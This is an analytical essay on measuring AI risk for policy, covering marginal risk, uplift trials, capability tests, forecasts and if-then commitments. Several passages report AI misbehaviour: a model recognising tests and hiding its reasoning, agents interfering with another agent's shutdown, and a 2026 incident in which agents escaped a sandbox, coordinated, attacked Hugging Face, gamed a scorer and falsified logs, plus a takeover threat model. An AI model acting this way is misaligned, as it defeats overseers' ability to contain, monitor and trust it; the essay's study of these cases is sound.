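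The participants' difficulties help explain the result. Models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. More intensive use of AI did not predict success at growing cells. The trial did not include experts, who may get more from the same models because they ask better questions and notice mistakes.

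The work in the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials secretly or carry out the whole project. The trial may also understate the effect of AI, because participants could not use it outside the sessions and developers have since released much better models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

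### From uplift to risk

An uplift study measures only part of marginal risk. Let N be the number of serious attempts at an attack each year and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is N × q. If N₀ and q₀ are the values without AI and N₁ and q₁ the values with it, and L is the loss from one attack, the yearly marginal risk is

(N₁q₁ − N₀q₀) × L.

Researchers can use a trial to compare q₁ with q₀ for the people and tasks it covers, but because they decide who takes part, they cannot use it to measure how many more people would attempt those tasks if they had a patient AI assistant.

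Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten attempted attacks a year without AI, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. That averages one successful attack per century, or 10,000 expected deaths a year. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. If it also doubled the number of attempts, it would add 18,000. A "modest" effect on beginners' success can therefore mean a large marginal risk, if the original danger is large enough and success at separate tasks carries over to whole attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that increases in risk should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

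If the original chance were instead 1 in 10 million, the same 1.4-fold effect would add less than one expected death a year, and an expensive rule against it would be hard to defend. Anyone who uses the trial to argue about policy has to supply the other numbers, which are mostly guesses.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological ones because they happen constantly and researchers can rehearse them safely. But Kapoor and colleagues complain that people often lump together cyber threats that need separate analysis, such as writing malware and finding flaws in other people's programs.

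*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) takes traditional attack methods as its baseline and counts a threat as marginal if frontier AI creates or amplifies it. The paper uses two standard descriptions of how attackers work to divide attacks on computer systems into seven steps, and examines how AI affects each one. It then examines AI's effect on defence in a similar way to predict whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. This is better than a single verdict for all of cybersecurity, because AI may help a great deal with one step and hardly at all with another.

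Small gains can compound along such a chain, however. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each of seven independent steps, the whole attack has a 21 percent chance of success. Raising the chance at each step to 95 percent, an improvement of less than a fifth, more than triples the overall chance to 70 percent. Judging each step separately can therefore understate the risk AI adds. It can also overstate that risk, because one step that AI cannot help with may stop the whole attack. Researchers need to analyze the individual steps and also test complete attacks, with skilled people attempting the same task for comparison.

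Marginal risk also depends on how much AI helps defenders. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then repair it. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to gain from this, partly because they have better access to their own systems. But defenders need money and staff to act. A large software company may repair a flaw within days, while a small hospital may run the old version for years, so AI could reduce the company's risk and increase the hospital's.

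### When AI is the existing technology

Choosing a baseline is the hardest part of measuring marginal risk, and it gets harder as capable models spread. Kapoor and colleagues gave a piece of code from a recent security vulnerability to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, and both spotted the problem. Llama 2 therefore added nothing beyond what ChatGPT already offered in this test. But both models may have added something compared with a world in which neither existed, and comparing them with each other cannot show how much.

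Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1 percent without AI, 3 percent with today's closed models, and 3.1 percent if a developer also releases a new open model. The open model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, and that of AI as a whole is 2.1. The first figure matters to a regulator deciding whether to stop the release, since stopping it would reduce the risk by only that much. A legislature deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to pass a law that covers every developer, needs the second.

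A company acting in good faith can still use marginal risk to justify a dangerous release. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, and either release alone would cause nearly all the harm, each can reason that its own model adds almost nothing because the other is coming anyway. Both release, and the harm occurs even though neither company's marginal risk was large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' expected systems into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A company that sets a danger threshold for its own models should therefore state whether its baseline includes rival models and whether it includes its own earlier ones. A government that can bind both companies should compare the releases with a world in which neither happens.

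A similar problem arises over time. Suppose a rule permits any model that raises a risk by no more than 10 percent over the models already available, and each new model raises it by 8 percent. Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is 116 percent higher than at the start, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA's comparison with open models already in circulation has the same problem if officials apply it to one release after another.

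NTIA had a sensible reason for the comparison, since banning a new model cannot recall those already released. It also said that the comparison matters mainly for policies that restrict the release of weights, and that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. Kapoor and colleagues can also reply that their method never required a moving baseline. They allow comparisons with several reference points, including hypothetical ones, and expect analysts to revise their results as models and defences change.

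These replies are adequate if officials use more than one baseline. They could compare each new model with its current rivals to decide about its release, and compare total risk with its level on a fixed date, such as the end of 2022, to track how it has changed. With a limit on total risk, officials would then catch the increase they had missed in ten separate approvals. The 2024 statement's comparison with search engines is closer to a fixed baseline, though search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to keep the internet group in their trial free of AI.

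### Loss of control

Older technology offers no obvious comparison for loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues did not attempt one. Their paper is about intentional misuse, and they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. The 2024 statement extended the method to all kinds of risk, including "extreme risks", without explaining what an analyst should do when there is no existing risk to subtract.

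If a risk was zero before AI, all of it is marginal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring the increase for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and treats rogue AI scenarios as a new risk. Defenders of the measure can fairly claim that this helps people who worry about loss of control, since nobody can dismiss their concern by saying that the same information is already on Wikipedia. But the measure contributes nothing in this case, because the analyst still has to estimate how likely the event is.

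Most of the six questions still apply with some rewriting. The analyst would describe an AI system, its permissions and the circumstances in which it might exceed them, instead of a criminal and his resources. Existing defences would include monitoring and the ability to shut the system down. Researchers could also set partial baselines by comparing the damage from an AI agent that breaks into a network with the damage human intruders do, or by comparing the same model with and without internet access. Such experiments would measure how much harm a system could do and how much a restriction would prevent, but not how often a system would escape its operators' control.

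## What can count as evidence for a catastrophe that has not happened

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, but a few years without one rule out very little. Opponents of regulation still sometimes treat that record as evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues recount that during the debate over SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom, correctly, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

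Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. By a common convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they cannot reject is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After three years without an AI catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the annual probability of one is 63 percent. After ten years, it is 26 percent. Three years is therefore too short to rule out even a 63 percent annual risk, an estimate hardly anybody holds. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take 299 years without a catastrophe. These calculations also assume that the risk is constant, but developers keep releasing more capable models, so the safety of 2023 models is a poor guide to the safety of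 2027 models.

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. At the 95 percent confidence level, nine successes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 28 percent on every flight. Casper and colleagues write that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Past survival is even weaker evidence that the risk of human extinction is low, because anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived so far, however high the risk was.

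Scientists can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a huge asteroid impact in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has also produced many small failures, but no known law connects their frequency with that of large ones.

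### What the academics accept

The 2024 statement's central rule can apply to catastrophic risk because the group behind it does not limit evidence to harms that have already occurred. The group's 2025 paper in Science calls defining credible evidence the first hurdle and notes that fields define it differently. In health policy, evidence usually means randomised trials or observational data. In economic policy, it also includes theory, such as forecasts for a whole economy. A central bank that raises interest rates because it expects inflation is acting on this broader kind of evidence, and is not expected to wait until prices have risen.

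The Science paper also sorts AI's risks by the state of the evidence, following the first *International AI Safety Report*. Scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output, bias and privacy violations are already causing harm. For large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, the authors see partial evidence, which may be growing. They therefore do not regard loss of control as mere speculation. Because experts make very different predictions about these risks, the authors want policymakers to help produce evidence faster.

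Bommasani and colleagues are more explicit in the California report they wrote for Newsom. One of its principles is that evidence-based policymaking includes "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", provided these rest on technical methods and historical experience. They list comparisons with past cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, or red teaming. They explain that medicine can insist on randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger, while AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They therefore interpret evidence as systematic analysis that takes account of new scientific findings and the wider context.

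Under this definition, a lawmaker could have good evidence of a catastrophic risk before anybody had died. That makes it much harder to use the central rule to block policy. But the principle does not rank the kinds of evidence it lists, so two people who accept it can still disagree about how strong the evidence from a simulation is.

### Capability tests

In a capability test, testers give a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program. If the model succeeds, they have shown that it can do the task under those conditions. A failure is less informative, since a better prompt or more time might have led to success. Neither result shows what the model will do when nobody is testing it.

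Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 20 percent of the safe ones. It flags 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 31 percent chance (80 in 260) of being dangerous. It clears 20 dangerous models and 720 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 2.7 percent chance (20 in 740) of being dangerous.

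Now suppose some dangerous models detect the test and behave safely until it ends, so the test catches only 40 percent of all dangerous models.

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Models flagged | Models cleared | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 dangerous, 180 safe | 20 dangerous, 720 safe | 31% | 2.7% |
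| 40% | 40 dangerous, 180 safe | 60 dangerous, 720 safe | 18% | 7.7% |

The difference between 2.7 and 7.7 percent can change a decision. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion loss, a $1 billion rule that lawmakers could repeal at any time was worth having if the risk had more than a 4 percent chance of being real. A lawmaker who starts at 10 percent should repeal the rule after a negative result from the better test (2.7 percent) but keep it after a negative result from the weaker one (7.7 percent). A positive result from the better test would justify even the irreversible $30 billion rule if no further study were coming, since 31 percent is above that rule's 12 percent threshold. If a conclusive study were a year away, waiting would still be better.

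A drop from 80 to 40 percent is plausible. It would occur if dangerous models recognised the test half the time and always behaved well when they did. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers charity, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. These findings make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of safety, and more tests of the same kind will not help much if a model recognises them all. They do not show that Astra is dangerous, because a harmless model can also notice a test.

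The example starts from a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. People who disagree about that number can still agree on how strong the test is. A positive result from the better test multiplies the odds of danger by four, whatever the starting point. Somebody who began at 1 percent should move to about 4 percent, and somebody who began at 30 percent should move to 63 percent.

### Whether a test measures what people claim

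The calculation treats "dangerous" as something a test can detect. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief for Stanford HAI, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) address whether a particular test does so. They ask exactly what is being claimed about a model, what the test covered, and whether the two match. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the brief's four authors, also signed the 2024 statement.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions so difficult that experts with doctorates answer only 65 percent correctly. Some developers have presented high scores on it as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the scores mostly support the much narrower claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim about general reasoning would need evidence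 from other kinds of problems.

Five kinds of validity can each be applied to a claim about safety. A company might announce, for example, that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it failed 50 hacking puzzles.

- Content validity: do the puzzles cover all the relevant cases? They may leave out tricking an employee into revealing a password.
- Criterion validity: do the results agree with an established measure?
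- Construct validity: do the puzzles measure hacking ability at all? The model may have refused to try, which is different from being unable to succeed.
- External validity: would the result hold outside the laboratory, where the model may have better tools and weeks to work?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the result?

Criterion validity is the hardest kind of validity to establish for a catastrophe. A medical researcher can check a new blood test against patients who later fell ill, but no AI model has caused mass deaths, so there are no such cases to check a danger test against. Smaller incidents are the best substitute, which is one reason to record them carefully.

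The brief focuses on claims about what models can do, but its method is also meant for claims about risk. It warns that a test that misses what matters for safety could create a false sense of security or lead to needless restrictions on safe systems. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others that found this problem in many tests of harmlessness, whose scores mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety score by training a more capable model.

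### Demonstrations, threat models and analogies

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers construct a situation in which a model could misbehave and watch what it does. For a September 2026 paper described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff tested whether one AI agent would interfere with the shutdown of another. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Across 17 models, the researchers observed interference in 38.3 percent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 percent in control experiments.

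The controls make this much better evidence than an anecdote, because they suggest that the interference was more than random error. The experiment refutes the claim that current models never interfere in this way. But the 38.3 percent rate comes from situations the researchers designed, and according to the article, it does not show that AI systems would resist a shutdown in the real world or could prevent one. A demonstration is strongest as proof that something can happen, and researchers can then vary the setting to learn what causes it.

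To connect a behaviour seen in a laboratory with a catastrophe, researchers need a threat model, which sets out the steps between the two. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, an agent might have to copy itself somewhere its developer does not look, avoid detection, obtain computing power and money, and gain influence over something dangerous. Researchers can test some of these steps separately, and defenders can look for the step that is easiest to block.

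However, a threat model is a poor source of probabilities. When a threat involves several steps, as a cyberattack does, disagreements about the chance of each step compound. If one sensible person gives each of five steps a 50 percent chance and another gives each 80 percent, their estimates for the whole path differ by a factor of about ten. There may also be paths that nobody has thought of, so showing that one path is blocked does not show that the danger is small.

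Historical analogies have a different weakness. People have compared AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we cannot infer from any of these whether anybody will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. They are right about the technology, but part of the risk depends on how people behave, and history is better evidence of that. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, and NASA launched it anyway. A lawmaker can reasonably infer that a company under pressure may also go ahead despite warnings, even if the technologies are not alike.

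### Forecasts

When other evidence runs out, people often ask experts for a number. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute organised a tournament on existential risk, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. Some were AI experts. Others were "superforecasters", who are generally trained to combine diverse information and avoid common biases. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, quote these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

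| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar cases, such as the accidents an insurer uses to price a car policy, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. The second is a reliable theory, like the one used to predict asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which they would trust only if the forecaster had been right before about similar things, and a good record on elections doesn't show that someone can predict human extinction.

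They add that scoring forecasters can hardly reveal who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet to be 95 percent sure of identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anybody who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure about a rare risk has a reason to guess high. People who worry about AI are also more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

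Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess is not enough, particularly when the burdens are heavy and fall on some groups more than others. They mention restrictions on open models as an example.

A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, though they give no number. They leave the argument for it to a later essay, and hold that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable principle for costly rules, but it only determines who has to produce the evidence, and doesn't show how large the risk is.

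Defenders of forecasting also point out that people who don't use numbers usually use vague words instead. One official may use "unlikely" for a 1 percent risk and another for a 30 percent risk, and neither will notice that they disagree. People who state numbers can then work out which future events would change their minds, and by how much. These are good reasons to make forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts are accurate.

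A better reply, I think, would drop the search for a single number and ask whether a decision depends on it. 

In the $1 trillion example, a rule that cost $25 million a year would be worth having even if the chance that the risk was real were only 0.1 percent, so people who put the chance at 1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent can both support it. A rule that makes sense only if the chance is above 5 percent cannot be justified by expert estimates, because the middle half of those estimates ranges from 0.25 to 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects. They disagree with the AI safety movement mainly about costly restrictions.

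### Harms that leave little evidence

Tests, demonstrations and incident records are available only if somebody produces and publishes them. Casper and colleagues argue that this biases the evidence on AI, because some harms leave much less of it than others.

Some harms stay hidden because companies do not disclose them, as with the Bing Chat episode. A lack of reports is therefore reassuring only if the public would probably have heard about any harm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI companies are having serious near misses, and that the public would hear of them only 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to 7.2 percent. If the public would hear of them 95 percent of the time, hearing nothing would lower it to about 0.6 percent.

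Other harms are hard to measure. Researchers can fairly easily test whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, and train it to stop. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained this way still showed subtler biases in the words and ideas they associated with different people. A lawmaker who relied on that test would conclude that the problem had gone away. Unprecedented harms leave the least evidence because there are no past cases to count.

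Researchers' interests and industry money also bias the evidence. Casper and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Birhane and others, which found that 100 influential machine learning papers emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Most AI research also comes from a few countries. Western studies of fairness tend to examine race and gender, but caste, religion and 22 official languages also divide people in India.

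Missing evidence is still not proof of harm. If it were, people could cite a lack of evidence to confirm any fear, and no company could ever show that its product was safe. The sensible approach is to ask, for each risk, what people would have seen by now if it were serious, and whether anybody was in a position to see it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The debate over loss of control gained a real case in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that they got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to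 do so.

OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

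The agents had a narrow aim. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but kept going because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, these efforts did not improve their scores. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small in scale.

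The agents clearly acted outside OpenAI's authority. OpenAI had not fully lost control, because it could still stop them, and it began shutting down the test runs on 19 July, the day a security alert exposed the activity. That was eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

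The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission and that one leading company's containment failed. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the agents did not show that they could cause deaths on any scale or survive a determined attempt to shut them down. They also showed no goal beyond passing a test and helping other agents pass theirs.

### How people interpreted it

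OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, went further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months the most capable agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. From there, she thinks, they might draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its research. The incident supports the early steps of this threat model, since agents did recruit each other and tamper with records, but there is no comparable evidence for the later ones.

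The security researcher Gary McGraw takes nearly the opposite view. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) quotes him as saying that the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agents, was "very badly engineered", and he rejects talk of runaway AI. Bad engineering explains how the agents got out, but it explains less fully why hundreds of them then attacked another company. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This explanation is simpler than a desire for power, but it is not reassuring, because companies build agents to try hard at tasks.

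Three Stanford scholars, none of whom had signed the 2024 statement, discussed the incident at an HAI event summarised in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (22 September 2026). The computer scientist Diyi Yang said that researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, but that the scale and complexity of the coordination were new. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, considered groups of interacting models a different scientific problem from a single chatbot, and said that the study of them was only beginning. If he is right, testing models one at a time could miss a danger that appears only when many work together.

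The political scientist Rob Reich worried less about the coordination than about what looked like deliberate deception. He saw "genuine cause for concern", given how little science explains the way frontier models behave. METR found that the agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer and were not mainly trying to deceive people, which qualifies his concern slightly. But Cotra points out that human investigators read the same records, so the technique could mislead them too.

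Bayes' rule helps locate the disagreement, which is about how much more likely such an incident would be if loss of control were a serious danger than if it were not. If it would be three times as likely, someone who had put the probability of serious danger at 10 percent should raise it to 25 percent. If McGraw is right that poor engineering would have produced the incident either way, the estimate should hardly change.

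Choosing between these readings requires knowing why the agents behaved as they did, and the fullest explanation so far is OpenAI's own. The company blames cheating to earn rewards, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting each other's goals. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. METR did not check OpenAI's report. Its investigators spent six days at the company, focused on one week in July, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR said it had disclosed any removal that was important to the conclusions.

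METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI can correct the behaviour if it came from a flaw in one training run, but if it comes from rewarding models for finishing difficult tasks, other companies' agents are likely to develop it too.

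## Agreeing responses in advance

People can agree on all the facts of the Hugging Face incident and still disagree about how much danger it points to. Bommasani and colleagues expected such disagreements to last. They proposed the blueprint, which would match conditions to responses, so that policy work could continue despite them.

Suppose one official sees an 80 percent chance that within five years AI will be able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and another sees a 2 percent chance. They are considering a rule that would cost $1 billion, but only if a model gained that ability. The first official expects the rule to cost $800 million. The second expects it to cost $20 million, because he doubts that it will ever apply. If both think the rule would be worth $1 billion once a model had the ability, both can vote for it today.

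They still have to agree that the rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks at that point. One of them might think that few criminals would use such a model, or that the proposed safeguards would not stop those who did.

More than two years later, there is no public record of the meetings the statement called for, and nobody appears to have published a blueprint. In their 2025 paper in *Science*, the authors discussed the idea in three sentences near the end and left it to future work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) builds on that paper and proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, lead the effort to form a scientific consensus. That could produce agreement on the evidence, but somebody would still have to write down the responses.

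### If-then commitments

AI companies had already started doing something similar. In 2024, the newsletter Transformer, which suspected that some calls for evidence were a way to avoid regulation, pointed out that the blueprint closely resembled if-then commitments. These are promises or rules, set in advance, that a specific finding will trigger a specific response. METR, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the UK government had developed the idea over the previous year.

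Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and must delay the model if they are not ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind by then, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework did not specify which safeguards each capability required. In December 2024 Karnofsky published a second Carnegie study, on which capabilities could serve as triggers.

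Transformer argued that anyone who wants policy to follow evidence should like if-then commitments, since no restriction applies until the evidence appears. Until then, a company only has to write a plan and test its models regularly. People who fear catastrophe also like the idea. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* notes that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others recommended such commitments in *Science* in 2024.

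### A sample entry

Karnofsky's example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A blueprint entry based on that example might look like this, though the scores, deadline and decision-maker are invented.

1. Condition: a model can advise somebody without specialist training so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that causes mass deaths.
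2. Test: the model answers questions about problems that come up in a laboratory, and testers mark it from 0 to 100. They believe the danger begins at about 80.
3. Trigger: the model scores 50. A laboratory trial can later lift the restrictions if it shows that the model gives beginners little help.
4. Response: the developer may release the model only if skilled testers, trying hard, reliably fail to get weapons advice out of it. It may keep the model only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If it cannot meet these conditions, it pauses.
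5. Decision: a government testing institute announces within 30 days whether the model has met the trigger.

The test is the hardest part to write. In the ideal experiment, beginners would try to make a real weapon, some with the model and some without, but nobody could allow that. A trial with a harmless virus, like the one Hong and colleagues ran, comes closest, but it is slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play the AI over a chat service. Researchers could see where beginners need help and turn the conversations into questions for a model. Most tests in use are much simpler sets of questions, which are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from dangerous, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

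The trigger in the example is 30 points below the danger level because testing and building safeguards take time. Karnofsky calls this gap a buffer. If d is the score at which the danger begins, g the number of points that new models gain each month, t the months that testing takes and s the months needed to build the safeguards, the trigger should be no higher than

d − g(t + s).

With a gain of 3 points a month, four months of testing and six months of work on safeguards, the trigger is 80 − 3 × 10 = 50. If progress doubled to 6 points a month, the trigger would have to be 20, and the old trigger of 50 would leave the safeguards five months late. The formula also shows why the response has to be ready beforehand. Transformer raised the concern that legislation might take 24 months after a model had crossed the line. Adding those months gives 80 − 3 × 34 = −22, so even a trigger of zero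 would be too late.

The drawback of a buffer is that some of the models it catches will be harmless. Using one also means acting on evidence that a danger is near, which is a lower standard than evidence that the danger exists. The central rule allows this as long as the developer can later remove the safeguards.

### Making the commitments binding

Transformer described three views on enforcement. Some people want companies to make the commitments voluntarily. Others want governments to require companies to write their own commitments and keep them, as SB 1047 would have done. A third group wants governments to write the commitments themselves. The article's author preferred the second approach. Reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests suggested that companies break voluntary promises under competitive pressure, but nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities to write specific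 triggers into law.

This compromise requires a company to keep its commitments but lets it choose weak ones. A careless developer could write a trigger that its models will never meet, which would put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

The Science paper notes that governments already use if-then rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, though it does not describe any. In the United States, for example, unemployment benefits can last longer once a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, and a town may evacuate when a river reaches a set height. Both rules rely on routine measurements by statisticians or engineers who gain nothing if the threshold isn't reached. AI has no comparable routine measurement, and the companies that would have to pause do most of the measuring.

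### When the tests stop giving answers

Anthropic has the longest experience with such commitments. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model if the model was far enough from the danger thresholds or if stronger safeguards were in place. To release a model without those safeguards, the company had to show that it was far enough from the thresholds, and doubt was a reason for more protection. Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content.

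Anthropic (2026) later admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests in biology, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

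When nearly all models pass a test, a pass gives almost no information about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models pass, and so do 90 percent of harmless ones. If a model had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the test, then by Bayes' rule a pass raises that chance to only 11 percent. Harder tests would help, but somebody has to write them before the models catch up.

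OpenAI has also acted without being certain of a model's capabilities. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February 2026, as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, "may meet" the highest level, "Critical".

Precaution of this kind works tolerably well inside a company. Anthropic found its safeguards feasible and the cost reasonable. But such precaution is a poor way to convince anyone else, and Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by other companies and governments. The blueprint was supposed to make that case, so it would have to specify in advance what a finding of "we cannot rule it out" triggers. If the finding triggers nothing, a company can release a dangerous model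 because the tests were poor. But nearly every strong new model will produce that finding, so sceptics will have little reason to sign if it always triggers the full response.

### The developer as judge

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released it with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

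The response to a Critical rating used to be stricter. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in force in 2024 allowed further development only of models that scored "high" or below after safeguards, and release only of those that scored "medium" or below. OpenAI has since revised the framework, and in September 2026 the response to a Critical rating was stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was preparing another revision in August, while it was still assessing Astra. An outsider who relied on the 2024 wording would have expected OpenAI to stop developing a model unless safeguards brought its rating below Critical. Restricting a model instead may well be a sensible way to reduce its risk, and the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing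 costs.

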